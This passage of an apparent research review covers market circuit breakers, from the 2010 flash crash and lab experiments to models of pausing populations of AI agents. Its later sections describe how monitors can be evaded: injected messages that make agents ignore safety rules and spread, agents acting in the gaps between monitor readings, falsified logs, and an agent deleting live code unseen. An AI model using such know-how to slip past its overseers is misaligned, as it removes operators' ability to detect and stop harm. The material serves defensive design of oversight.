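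The Nasdaq and Tokyo results may both be right, because they measure different things. Hautsch and Horvath compare a market that has a pause rule with one that does not, so their estimate includes any nervousness the rule itself creates. Kasahara and Yamada compare shares that all trade under the same rule, so they measure only the effect of the pause. A rule could make traders more nervous while each pause still calms them. Anyone testing a pause for AI agents would have to measure both effects, and comparing paused with unpaused agents under the same rule would miss the effect of the rule itself.

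### 6 May 2010: a five-second pause in one contract

The flash crash began in S&P 500 futures, at a time when investors were already worried about Greek debt. According to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, a large fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The company set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

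High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts at first, then began to sell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster, because it treated volume as a sign of plentiful buyers even though there were hardly any. As Hautsch and Horvath note, the regulators concluded that volume is not a reliable measure of liquidity.

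The futures fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The safeguard triggers when orders about to execute would push the price too far at once, not when the price has fallen a set distance over the day. It holds those orders while new ones arrive. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to rise. A little over 20 minutes later it had regained most of the loss.

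The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, well into the recovery, so the original seller's exit does not explain why the price turned. The five-second pause may plausibly have broken the loop between the high-speed firms and given other buyers time to respond. But this is only one event, the price had fallen far enough to attract buyers anyway, and nobody can show that it would have kept falling without the pause.

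The market-wide halt was not triggered because the Dow never fell to the first limit. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading that late in the afternoon.

The pause did not protect individual shares, many of which were still falling. Trading firms' systems had automatically stopped trading because prices were moving so fast, and each firm that withdrew left fewer orders for the rest. Some sell orders then met only placeholder bids that nobody had expected to be used. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, some at a cent a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

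### 24 August 2015: more than a thousand separate pauses

The Limit Up-Limit Down pauses were in force by 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. The S&P 500 fell by about 5% in the first minutes, too little for a market-wide halt. Many shares on the NYSE opened late, and others opened and then paused. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 securities that day.

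Most of those securities were exchange-traded funds, which own a set of shares and are themselves traded like shares. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its contents because dealers profit from any gap. If a fund's contents are worth $100 a share and the fund trades at $98, a dealer buys the fund and sells the contents. The purchases push the fund's price back up.

Dealers could not do this safely that morning. When some of the shares a fund held had not opened and others had paused, nobody knew exactly what the fund's holdings were worth, and a dealer who bought the fund might be unable to sell those shares against it. Many dealers traded less or withdrew. The prices of two large funds that tracked the S&P 500 then moved far apart. At their lowest points, one was down about 8% and the other about 26%, although they owned practically the same shares.

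The pauses also slowed the recovery of prices. When a fund reopened far below its value, its new price band was set around that low price. If buyers then pushed the price up quickly, it reached the top of the band and trading paused again. The exchanges have since changed how funds and shares reopen. The price in a reopening auction can now move only in steps, and other exchanges wait for the auction to finish.

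Each pause in 2015 followed a rule based only on the security's own price, without regard to which securities depended on one another. The pauses interrupted the price information that dealers needed to keep prices consistent across the rest of the market. The 2010 pause, by contrast, stopped trading in the contract where the loop was running, while most other trading continued. The late openings, the uncertainty about China and the wave of early selling also contributed to the mispricing in 2015.

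A population of AI agents could have the same weakness if each agent had its own limit. Suppose one agent checks invoices and fifty others pay them. If a limit stops only the checking agent, the others may wait, or they may pay unchecked invoices. The operator would need to know which agents rely on which others before deciding what to stop.

### Spillovers to securities that keep trading

Studies of more ordinary days also find that a pause affects other securities. In *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, Cui and Gozluklu (2016) examined American shares under the first single-share pause rule and found that while one share was paused, volume and volatility rose in others that were still trading. They attribute this to two kinds of speculation. Momentum traders, who buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, move to similar shares. Pairs traders bet on the price gap between the shares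 of two related companies, and when one share is paused, they can adjust their position only by trading the other.

Hautsch and Horvath also find that after a pause, the paused share's own price moved less closely with the market and with other companies in its industry than after similar price moves without a pause. That makes its price less useful for judging what related shares or funds are worth.

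The evidence from London is more favourable. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) uses data from July and August 2011 to measure how suspending trading in one FTSE 100 company affected the others, both in its own sector and elsewhere. It concludes that in falling markets such suspensions can help to stabilise the market as a whole. The American and London results do not necessarily conflict, because a pause can both send traders to related shares and stop a misleading price from alarming everyone who watches it. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the share's price was moving because of the company's own news or because of selling that had already spread across the market.

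## Laboratory experiments and simulated markets with halts

Unlike researchers who study real exchanges, those who run laboratory experiments can compare the same market with and without a halt, and they know the asset's true value because they decide what it pays. In the experiments so far, halts have not reliably brought prices closer to true value, and in one experiment short halts were associated with larger pricing errors. A halt did help when traders kept receiving good information while the market was stopped. Results from simulations with programmed traders are more favorable to halts, partly because the cause of the simulated price fall goes away by itself.

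### Trading with and without a halt

*An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 1999; journal version 2001) divided 72 people into nine markets of eight traders. Nearly all were master's students with some training in finance. In three markets a large price move closed trading for the rest of the period, in three it stopped trading for 30 seconds, and in three nothing interrupted trading.

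The students traded certificates by calling out offers. Each certificate paid a random dividend, $5 on average, at the end of each of three periods, so it was worth about $15 at the start. Each period lasted up to three minutes. Two of the eight traders privately learned more about the remaining dividends before the second period, and the other six learned the same information before the third. The traders then started again with new certificates, six times in all. They kept 10% of their profits and earned about $30 each for two hours.

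After every trade, an experimenter compared the price with a reference value, which was $15 in the first period. If the price was between 5% and 10% away, the experimenter drew a card from a deck in which half the cards said "stop". If it was more than 10% away, nine in ten cards said "stop". So no single price was certain to stop trading, much as Subrahmanyam had suggested for real exchanges. The experiment can therefore show whether people hurry to trade when a halt is possible, but it is a poor test of whether they rush to trade as the price nears a known limit.

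| Result | Closure | 30-second halt | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time open, out of 180 seconds | 88 | 160 | 180 |
| Trades per period | 2.78 | 4.93 | 5.54 |
| Trades per minute, averaged over periods | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Trades per minute, all trades divided by all open time | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Second periods whose last price fitted the private information | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

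The halts had no significant effect on how far prices were from true value. Private information had a much larger effect. When only two traders had it, prices were on average 21% away from the value it implied, compared with 6% in the first period and 11% in the third. Closures may have kept some prices from reaching their new level (last row of the table), but a difference of that size could easily be chance with so few markets.

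Ackert and colleagues conclude that the threat of closure made people trade sooner, because the average rate was 2.6 trades a minute with closures and 1.8 without interruptions. Part of that gap comes from the way they averaged. If the first trade of a period comes after ten seconds and closes the market, that period counts as six trades a minute, even if nobody hurried. Dividing all trades by all open time gives almost the same rate in all three kinds of market. But some of the gap may be real, because Ackert and colleagues report that their conclusion holds when they count only trades before the first interruption, which treats closures and short halts more alike.

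The traders' comments are better evidence. In the markets with closures, many wrote afterwards that they had traded sooner because trading might stop. In the markets with 30-second halts, nobody wrote this, and several said the halt gave them time to think. This fits the idea that people hurry when a halt would shut them out for good and wait when it would only delay them.

### Halts when there was nothing to know

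*Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 2002) reports a second experiment, in which halts had a better chance of helping. It again used nine markets of eight traders and the same three rules. Each certificate paid a single dividend between $3.50 and $6.50, with an average of $5. In each period there was a 50% chance that two traders knew the dividend in advance, and uninformed traders could not tell whether anyone did.

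In 8 of the 15 periods, no trader had inside information about the certificate's value. Its expected value was then $5, so any large price move away from $5 was a mistake. A trader might see someone pay $5.60, suspect that the buyer knew something, and pay $5.80. A halt could have given everyone time to notice that there was no news.

The short halts did not have this effect. In the later periods without private information, 52% of trades in the markets with 30-second halts were at least 10% away from $5, compared with 11% in the markets with closures and 5% in those without interruptions. Short halts occurred in nine of these periods, and in seven of the nine the price then moved further from $5 or stayed close to where it had stopped.

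Ackert and colleagues suggest that the traders spent the 30 seconds thinking about meaningless price moves and convinced themselves that somebody was informed. The rule may also have contributed, because after a halt the experimenters measured further moves from the last price before it, not from $5. If trading stopped at $6, a return to $5 was a move of nearly 17% and had a 50% chance of stopping trading again. Price bands similarly slowed the recovery of American funds on 24 August 2015.

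The difference is less certain than it looks from these percentages, because all the short halts happened in three markets. If traders in one market get into the habit of overpaying, their later trades repeat that habit but are counted as separate evidence. When Ackert and colleagues compared whole markets instead of single trades, the difference between short halts and no interruptions fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

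Halts had no significant effect on the speed of trading in this experiment. When two traders did know the dividend, halts did not stop the price from moving towards it. *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, a review that Ackert wrote for the British Government Office for Science, describes a 1990 experiment by Coursey and Dyl in which prices adjusted best when nothing restricted trading, and suspensions caused larger losses than price limits.

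### A halt during a run

Neither of Ackert's experiments gave traders a reason to fear that others would sell first. *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2018; published in *Experimental Economics* in 2020) reports an experiment designed around that fear. Eighty undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played many short rounds in groups of four and earned about $17 each.

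Each player starts a round with one share and decides only when, if ever, to sell it. The first share sold brings 8 points, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 2. The round ends at a random moment, after 32 seconds on average. In half of all rounds, each share still held at the end pays 20 points. In the other half, players who still have a share must sell it at the remaining prices. Every four seconds, all four players see the same signal about which ending is coming. In some sessions the signals were right 67.5% of the time, and in others only 53%.

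The group does best if nobody sells early. If the round ends badly, the four shares bring 20 points in total whatever the players do. If it ends well, anyone who sold early gave up 20 points for 8 at most. But each player would like to sell before the others. Let *p* be the chance of a bad ending. If nobody else sells early, a forced sale brings 5 points on average, so keeping the share is worth

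20 × (1 − *p*) + 5 × *p*.

Selling first brings 8 points, which is better once *p* is above 80%. A player who expects to be last in a forced sale, and so to get only 2 points, does better by selling first once *p* is above 67%. The first sale should therefore come when the chance of a bad ending is between 67% and 80%.

The students sold much sooner. Without a circuit breaker, the first sale came when the chance of a bad ending was on average 58% in the sessions with good signals and 52%, barely above even odds, in those with poor ones.

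In half the sessions the market had a circuit breaker. If a second player tried to sell within three seconds of the first, the second sale failed and nobody could sell for ten seconds, though players still received signals. This halt could happen only once a round. With good signals, groups with a circuit breaker earned 6.7 percentage points more of the possible 80 points than groups without one in rounds that ended well. With poor signals, they earned 5.6 points less, and the first sale came about three seconds sooner.

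The benefit is better established than the harm. It was just as large in the second half of the sessions, when the students knew the game, while the loss with poor signals shrank to 2.4 points. Neither that loss nor the hurry to sell was still statistically significant. Both effects are also modest. A single early sale lowers a group's result by 15 percentage points, so the circuit breaker prevented less than half a sale per group in a round that ended well.

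Magnani and Munro attribute the difference to what players learned during the ten-second freeze, when two new signals usually arrived. Both signals were correct 46% of the time in sessions with good signals and 28% of the time in sessions with poor ones. Players with poor signals mostly learned little from the freeze.

However, the game's design favors circuit breakers because selling early never helps the group. Any rule that stops people from selling will raise their earnings unless it also makes them sell sooner. Some of the gain did not depend on learning, since roughly a quarter of frozen rounds would have ended before the market reopened. On a real exchange, some sellers have good reason to sell, and a halt makes them worse off.

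A freeze could also bunch sales together. In one round that ended badly, more bad signals arrived while the market was frozen, and the chance of a bad ending rose above 95%. Two of the three remaining players sold as soon as trading resumed. Without the freeze, they would probably have sold at different times. AI agents could similarly act at the same time when an operator restarts them, if they all received the same bad news during the pause.

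The small stakes limit what all three experiments can show about panic. A student who sold a share for 8 points when it would have paid 20 lost about 22 cents. Nobody had borrowed money, faced a margin call or stood to lose a job, so the experiments leave out the forced selling that made October 1987 dangerous. They may understate how strongly people rush to trade when a market is about to close. The participants' inexperience may have the opposite effect, because professional traders might not have sold on such weak signals or mistaken a random price for news.

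### Markets made of programmed traders

A simulated market can have many more traders than a laboratory experiment. The researcher writes a rule for each trader and a rule for matching orders, and the traders' orders determine the price. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, used 1,000 traders and one stock with a fixed true value of 10,000. The traders take turns, and each turn is one step of simulated time.

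Each trader expects a return equal to

(*w*₁ × gap to true value + *w*₂ × recent price change + *w*₃ × random noise) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃),

where the weights *w* differ from trader to trader. Suppose the price has fallen from 9,500 to 9,000. The gap to true value is about +10.5% and the recent change about −5.4%. Leaving out the noise, a trader who gives both equal weight expects the price to rise to about 9,230. A trader who gives the recent change five times as much weight expects it to fall to about 8,760. The first will tend to buy and the second to sell.

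Mizuta and Yagi caused a crash by turning 15% of orders into mistaken sales at the best available price for 30,000 steps. Traders whose losses grew too large also began to sell at any price, but did so less often as time passed and they reconsidered what the share was worth. With no rule to slow the decline, the price fell by about 2,050 points and kept falling after the mistaken sales ended.

They then compared a price limit with a circuit breaker. Both measured the price against its level a set number of steps earlier. When a trader tried to sell below the permitted range, the price limit raised the order to the lowest permitted price. The circuit breaker temporarily stopped all orders and cancellations. The table gives the average fall over 100 runs for a few settings. The last column covers a second kind of price limit, which rejected orders outside the range instead of moving them.

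| Permitted move | Circuit breaker | Price limit | Price limit that rejects orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points in 10,000 steps | 315 | 315 | 298 |
| 20 points in 2,000 steps | 207 | 302 | 210 |
| 50 points in 1,000 steps | 702 | 1,227 | 914 |
| 500 points in 20,000 steps | 503 | 906 | 895 |

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the first row. A limit of 100 points in 10,000 steps lets the price fall by about 300 points during the 30,000 steps of mistakes, close to the simulated 315. Such a rule works only if the fall it permits is slower than the fall without it, which was about 0.05 points a step.

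Price limits did worse when their time window was shorter than the 10,000 steps that an order stays on the book. With a limit of 20 points in 2,000 steps, sell orders collect at 9,980. The limit then moves down to 9,960, and more orders collect there while the first ones are still waiting. After several moves, buyers have to fill all these orders before the price can rise. In one run, about 1,250 shares were on offer in the 100 points above the price when the mistakes ended, compared with at most 250 under the circuit breaker. Rejecting the orders instead of moving them removed nearly all the difference.

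Mizuta and Yagi conclude that, apart from this problem with short windows, the two rules are basically equally effective when their settings match. Their figures show another exception at 500 points in 20,000 steps. The window was long enough, but the price limit still allowed a much larger fall than the halt did, and rejecting orders hardly helped. A likely reason is that the mistakes last for a fixed time whether or not the market is open, so one long halt can outlast most of them, while a price limit lets the mistaken sales continue more slowly.

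The same assumption makes the simulation a poor guide to faults that persist after a halt. Knight Capital's servers would have kept sending unwanted orders after any pause, and an AI agent that resumes with the same instructions and memory may continue the behavior that made its operator stop it. Mizuta and Yagi limit their preference for circuit breakers to price falls caused by erroneous orders and to rules on single shares. They warn that the result might differ if the true value changed or if the rule applied to a share index.

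Hand-written rules also fix in advance what the traders can do. These traders do not know that a halt is possible, so they cannot rush to sell before one, and the simulation cannot produce a magnet effect. Wan and colleagues cite a less favourable result from another simulated market, based on Chinese trading rules, in which price limits pushed volatility into later days and interfered with trading.

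### Language models as traders

Simulated traders built on language models don't need a hand-written rule for every decision, and in principle they could react to a halt they had read about. Many simulations with such models address other questions. *Shachi* (2025) describes StockAgent, in which 50 agents trade two stocks, take out loans and post on a forum. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) uses a language model's answers to set how different kinds of traders behave in a Bitcoin crash.

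*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the regulator's job instead. Shortly before a simulated crash, the model must choose between making an indebted trader sell early and posting a standing offer to buy. The simulator then runs both choices on the same market, so the loss from choosing wrongly is known exactly. Letting the model first try the choices on a copy of the market reduced that loss by 57% on average, though the estimate is imprecise and comes from the one model with complete results. A halt was not one of the choices, but researchers could test one in the same way.

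*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tests halts in a simulated market. Wang and Saxena first asked three language models what they would do with a shareholding after various pieces of news. All three sold everything after a single fake headline, and again after the false press release that wiped $2.2 billion off Emulex's market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Wang and Saxena then filled the simulated market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions.

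With 400 such agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole holding in one order and all the orders arrived in the same round of decisions. The US trading pause for single stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. The selling may have ended before the rule's 15-second wait was up. Even without a fake headline, 400 agents that sold whenever prices fell deepened a crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

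Two other controls prevented both effects. One froze an agent's orders without waiting for the language model to decide, and the other set a fixed limit on losses that the model could not override. Wang and Saxena also examined 15 published designs for trading agents and found that none described a halt that works without the model. Their results are good evidence for putting the stop outside the model, where the model's slow or bad decisions cannot delay it. But these controls belong to the agents' own trading systems, so they are closer to a broker's checks than to a pause of the whole population triggered by an aggregate measure.

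The test also favours a freeze because its headline is false, so nobody gains by selling on it. If the headline were true, a freeze would leave the agents' owners holding shares that were losing value. The agents also repeated decisions that Wang and Saxena had measured beforehand, so they could not anticipate a freeze and sell sooner. To find out whether AI agents produce a magnet effect, researchers would have to tell some live agents about the limit and compare them with others that did not know about it.

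## Mathematical models of stopping a population of AI agents

A pause can limit harm that builds up over minutes or hours, if the operator notices the harm and stops the agents in time. It can do much less about a single irreversible action, such as a payment that is final once sent. Mathematical models estimate how much a pause helps in each case, but their inputs are invented, not measured from real agents.

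Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse a population of agents roughly as a bank supervisor analyses a banking system. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and its views are theirs alone. They use simulations to check their mathematics, but these cannot show that real agents behave as the equations assume.

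### When one harmful event causes others

Suppose someone finds a message that tricks an agent into ignoring its safety rules, and the agent passes it on through a shared tool. Each agent it tricks may pass it to more. Nagaraj and Lee describe this with a Hawkes process, a standard model of events that come in clusters, such as earthquakes and their aftershocks. In this model, each event raises the chance of further events for a while.

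The branching ratio, *b*, is the average number of further harmful events that one harmful event directly causes. If *b* is 0.5, then 100 events that start on their own cause 50 more, which cause 25, and so on, for a total of 200. Adding up the whole series gives

average rate of events = base rate ÷ (1 − *b*),

where the base rate counts only events that no earlier event caused. A ratio of 0.5 doubles the rate, and a ratio of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it again, so near 1 a small increase in how much agents influence one another makes a large difference. At 1 or above the sum has no finite value, and the average rate keeps growing until something stops it.

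An aggregate trigger measures the rate but not the ratio. A population with a ratio of 0.9 can run steadily at ten times its base rate, while one with a ratio of 1.2 may be about to grow out of control even though its rate is still well below the limit. To tell them apart, an operator has to watch how large the total is and how fast it is growing.

#### Splitting the population

A pause interrupts the chain of events but does not change the ratio, so the chain can start again if the agents restart with the same links and memories.

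Splitting the population into isolated groups lowers the ratio *b*, the average number of further events that each event directly causes. Suppose *b* is 1.5 and those further events are spread evenly across all the agents. If the operator divides the agents into two halves with no links between them, each event causes only the 0.75 events that fall in its own half. An initial 100 events then grow to 400 in total instead of growing without end. With *m* equal groups, the ratio falls to *b* ÷ *m*.

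This result depends on the agents not replacing the links they lose. If each agent sends twice as many messages to the half it can still reach, the ratio goes back to 1.5, and the split only confines the outbreak to one group. Nagaraj and Lee work out the size of a confined outbreak in an earlier chapter. With a ratio of 2 inside each group, a major outbreak reaches about 80% of the group where it starts. That is 40% of the population if there are two groups, and 5% if there are sixteen.

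The operator also has to cut every kind of link. Harm can spread through the passwords and tools that agents share, or through messages in which one agent persuades another to act, and the ratios for these two routes are added together in the model. If the shared systems have a ratio of 0.8, harm that spreads only through them dies out. If messages add a ratio of 0.4, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the population. If messages alone have a ratio above 1, isolating the shared systems does not contain the outbreak, however many groups the operator creates. The total probably overstates the danger somewhat, because it is only accurate if a persuaded agent spreads harm as readily as a hacked one.

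#### Why the ratio is hard to measure

Even in the simulations, where the true ratio was known, the estimated event rate varied so much at a ratio of 0.95 that Nagaraj and Lee left it out of their accuracy figures. Real operators would also have trouble telling what caused a burst. Suppose a thousand agents run on the same model, and a faulty update makes each delete a file. The number of deletions jumps as it would in a cascade, but no agent influenced any other, so splitting them up would not have helped. A pause would at most stop them repeating the mistake.

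The ratio may also rise under stress, when it matters most, because Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that agents rely on one another more under pressure. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed the crowd less often than finance professionals had in the original experiment. Models instructed to maximise profit did begin to copy others when copying was profitable. According to Nagaraj and Lee, no experiment has tested whether stress has the same effect. If it does, a ratio measured in calm conditions will be too low for stressful ones.

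### The race between the harm and the stop

The damage from harmful activity depends on the reaction delay, the time from when the activity starts to when the stop takes effect. Suppose the number of messages between agents doubles every five minutes, and the operator sets a limit at four times the normal number. The messages reach the limit and trigger an alarm after ten minutes. If confirming the alarm and stopping the agents takes another ten minutes, the number doubles twice more and reaches 16 times normal. About 80% of the messages in those 20 minutes come after the alarm. Lowering the limit to twice normal would halve the peak, and so would cutting the wait after the alarm to five minutes.

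Growth this fast does not require an extreme branching ratio. If each event causes 1.5 others after an average wait of 3.6 minutes, the rate doubles about every five minutes (assuming exponentially distributed waits). Software can respond much faster. With an average wait of ten seconds, the rate would double about every 14 seconds, and a stop that depended on a person reading an alert would almost certainly come too late.

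Nagaraj and Lee study steadier growth, in which a measure of risk drifts towards a dangerous level while also moving up and down at random. They model one agent under the watch of several monitors, but the same formula applies to any total that moves in this way. Let *g* be the distance to the dangerous level, *v* the drift per minute, *s* the size of the random movements and *w* the reaction delay. The chance that the measure reaches the dangerous level before the stop takes effect is

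Φ((*vw* − *g*) ÷ (*s*√*w*)) + exp(2*vg* ÷ *s*²) × Φ((−*vw* − *g*) ÷ (*s*√*w*)),

where Φ is the same normal probability as in the formula for the magnet effect. The first part is the chance that the measure is past the dangerous level when the stop arrives. The second part adds the cases in which it crossed that level earlier and came back.

The table gives the results for a distance of 10 and a drift of 1 a minute.

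| Reaction delay | Chance of a breach, small random movements (*s* = 1) | Chance of a breach, larger random movements (*s* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.7% | 34% |
| 10 minutes | 56% | 66% |
| 15 minutes | 93% | 81% |

Without random movements, the measure would reach the dangerous level after ten minutes. When the movements are small, the operator is fairly safe if stopping the agents takes five minutes and almost certain to fail if it takes fifteen. When the movements are larger, even five minutes is too long about a third of the time. An operator who chooses a noisy total as the measure therefore needs a wider margin or a faster stop.

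Much of the reaction delay can come from detection. A monitor's readings are noisy, so it needs several to be reasonably sure that something has changed, and more if the operator wants fewer false alarms. In one example, a trading agent drifts towards its borrowing limit, which it would reach in 20 seconds. The monitors need about 35 readings to detect the drift. If they take one every tenth of a second, detection takes about 3.5 seconds, and the stop takes effect almost immediately afterwards. If they take one every 30 seconds, detection takes more than 17 minutes.

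The delay also determines which incidents an operator can detect. If agents misbehave for two minutes and then return to normal, a system that needs five minutes of readings will usually miss the incident. Lengthening the pause does not help, because an undetected incident never triggers one.

### When a delayed alarm causes swings

Delay can also destabilise a population that would otherwise be stable. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models agents that gain by breaking a rule but risk a penalty. An authority penalises more often when more agents break the rule, but it relies on old figures. While those figures show little rule-breaking, penalties are rare and rule-breaking spreads. Once the figures show the increase, penalties become frequent and remain so after many agents have stopped, so rule-breaking falls too far and the cycle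 starts again.

If *x* is the share of agents that break the rule, it changes at the rate

*x*(1 − *x*) × (*a* − *C* × *p*),

where *a* is the gain from breaking the rule, *C* is the cost of a penalty, and *p* is the chance of one, which depends on what *x* was some time ago. Without a delay, *x* settles at a level *x*₀ where the gain equals the expected penalty. Itkin proves that this balance becomes unstable once the delay exceeds

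π ÷ (2 × *k* × *a* × *x*₀(1 − *x*₀) × (1 − *a* ÷ *C*)),

where *k* measures how abruptly the authority switches from tolerating rule-breaking to penalising it. Suppose the gain is 0.5, the penalty costs 1, and half the agents break the rule at the balance point. With *k* at 10, the population tolerates a delay of about 2.5 time units. With *k* at 20, it tolerates only about 1.3.

A circuit breaker goes from no action to a full stop at a single threshold, which is the most abrupt response possible. In this formula, the longest delay it can have without causing swings therefore shrinks towards zero. The swings stay within bounds, but the operator would repeatedly stop and restart the agents.

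Cycling is mainly a danger with an alarm that switches itself off as soon as the figures improve. A pause that lasts until a person ends it cannot cycle on its own. The American 7% halt also avoids cycling because it can stop trading only once a day.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network. Agents with fixed behavior never produced large swings, however long the delay. Agents that broke the rule whenever the alarm looked low were stable without a delay, but large swings appeared in 96% of runs once the delay reached eight steps. Agents that learned from past penalties did better with a delay, though large swings still appeared in 66% of runs at 20 steps. These agents were often unstable even without a delay.

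The simulated agents are simple programs that face individual penalties, whereas a pause would stop a whole population of language models. Still, the comparison suggests a risk in letting agents see how close they are to a limit. An agent that speeds up whenever it sees room below the limit would behave like the simulated agents that swung the most.

### What monitors miss

Some harmful behaviour does not change anything the operator measures. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a coding agent whose monitors count its destructive operations but do not record what it destroys. If the agent switches from deleting scratch files to deleting live code at the same rate, the count stays flat. To detect the switch, the operator needs a monitor that records the targets. Adding more monitors of the same kind or reading them more often would not help.

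A total across thousands of agents discards even more detail, so an aggregate trigger is especially vulnerable to this problem. An attacker who knows what the operator counts can also choose harm that the count leaves out, and Nagaraj and Lee assume attackers will do so.

Extra monitors also add little if they share the same errors. Suppose *N* monitors each have an error variance of σ², and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their average is

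σ² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *N*).

If the correlation is 0.5, five monitors reduce the variance to 60% of a single monitor's, and a hundred reduce it only to 50.5%. Five monitors that all read the same activity log are an extreme case, because anyone who falsifies the log misleads all five.

One dishonest monitor can move the average or total of the monitors' reports by any amount. The median withstands false reports from almost half the monitors. However, when every monitor is honest, the median's variance is about 57% higher than the average's, so detection takes about 57% longer.

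Controls can hide the behaviour they restrain. If a rate limit lets through at most 1,000 messages a minute, the number delivered never exceeds 1,000, however many the agents try to send. Nagaraj and Lee would therefore have monitors record what agents attempt, including what a control blocks. This matters for the graded scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, which can slow particular agents or make their transactions more expensive before it pauses all agents. If the operator counted only completed transactions, these earlier measures could keep the total below the level that triggers the pause.

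If ten monitors each take a reading every ten minutes, the gap between readings is ten minutes when they all read at once and one minute when they take turns. Taking turns does not change the average time needed to collect enough evidence, because the number of readings is the same. But an agent that knows the schedule could act in the gaps, so Nagaraj and Lee recommend shifting each reading by a small random amount, which keeps every gap below two minutes.

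Even good monitors detect events, not their underlying cause. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), which models the decision to leave an AI in charge or return control to a person, also assumes that risk comes in self-exciting bursts. Its decision rule can use the record of past events but not the hidden error behind them.

### Irreversible actions

A fast stop deals with only part of the risk. Nagaraj and Lee estimate the chance of a breach by adding three parts: ordinary fluctuations that happen to cross the limit, harmful behaviour that the operator stops too late, and sudden irreversible actions. Suppose that over a month ordinary fluctuations contribute 2% and irreversible actions 5%, and that there is a 20% chance of a harmful episode like the one in the table with small random movements. The total is about 7% with a five-minute reaction delay and 18% with a ten-minute delay.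 At five minutes, most of the risk comes from irreversible actions, and a faster stop hardly reduces it.

In their model, a catastrophic irreversible action takes no time at all and arrives at random with a constant hazard, which is its rate per unit of time. The chance of at least one such action is

1 − exp(−hazard × time).

A hazard of 0.01 a day gives a 26% chance that the agents will take the action within 30 days. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the operator cannot change this figure while the agents are running, whether by adding monitors, lowering the alarm threshold or gaining greater powers to intervene. The operator can lower it only in advance, by removing the agents' ability to take the action. Trading firms similarly block oversized orders before those orders reach the exchange, because nobody can count on reversing a completed trade.

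#### Does stopping the agents really change nothing?

The conclusion follows directly from the assumption that no intervention during operation affects the hazard. The simulation does not test this assumption, because Nagaraj and Lee drew the time of the catastrophe independently of the operator's actions. They defend it by arguing that the operator learns of an instantaneous action only after it has happened.

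That is correct for a pause triggered by the action itself. But a pause can begin for other reasons, and paused agents do not send payments. An operator who paused every agent on 15 of the 30 days, chosen at random, would cut the chance from 26% to 14% without detecting anything. So the result holds for monitoring that leaves the agents running until the irreversible action occurs, but not for a complete stop.

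A pause could reduce the risk much more if visible warnings preceded a catastrophe. Suppose the hazard is normally 0.002 a day, which adds up to 0.06 over 30 days. Once during the month, the agents behave abnormally for 12 hours, which adds 0.02 an hour, or 0.24 in all. The total is 0.30, which again gives a 26% chance of catastrophe. If the operator pauses the agents one hour into the abnormal period and fixes the cause, the total falls to 0.08 and the chance to about 8%. If the pause comes after six hours, the chance is about 16%. Nagaraj and Lee consider a hazard that varies like this but assume that the operator cannot end the abnormal period.

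The value of a pause depends on how often warnings come before irreversible harm. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for sudden growth in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking over an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. Each could be a useful trigger, but only if it tends to appear early enough for the operator to respond before the damage occurs.

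An operator can also create time to respond. If every payment waits 15 minutes before becoming final, and the reaction delay is 10 minutes, a pause can cancel the first harmful payment. Nagaraj and Lee accept that their result does not apply in this case. They class the waiting period as prevention because the operator must build it into the system beforehand. But the waiting period and the pause depend on each other here, since the wait helps only if someone stops the payment before it ends.

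#### Many smaller losses

The 26% is the chance of at least one catastrophe, but many accidents consist of thousands of smaller actions whose harm adds up. At Knight Capital, a stop after five minutes would have prevented most of the unwanted trades, though it could not have undone those already made.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates losses that build up in this way. Fifty purchasing agents are each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, but their company will tolerate a total exposure of only $250,000. An alert about rising prices then gives them all a reason to buy at the same time. Every purchase passes the checks on individual orders, but the total exceeds the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With a thousand agents, the total reaches 48 times the limit.

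Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested a circuit breaker that stops all the agents once losses reach a limit. Losses end at 1.03 times the limit if the breaker receives loss data immediately, but at 2.2 times the limit if the data arrives 50 time steps late, which is hardly better than having no breaker. The buying rush lasts only 50 steps, so most of it is over before the breaker trips. Setting the breaker to trip earlier would leave more room for the delay, but would also stop the agents needlessly more often.

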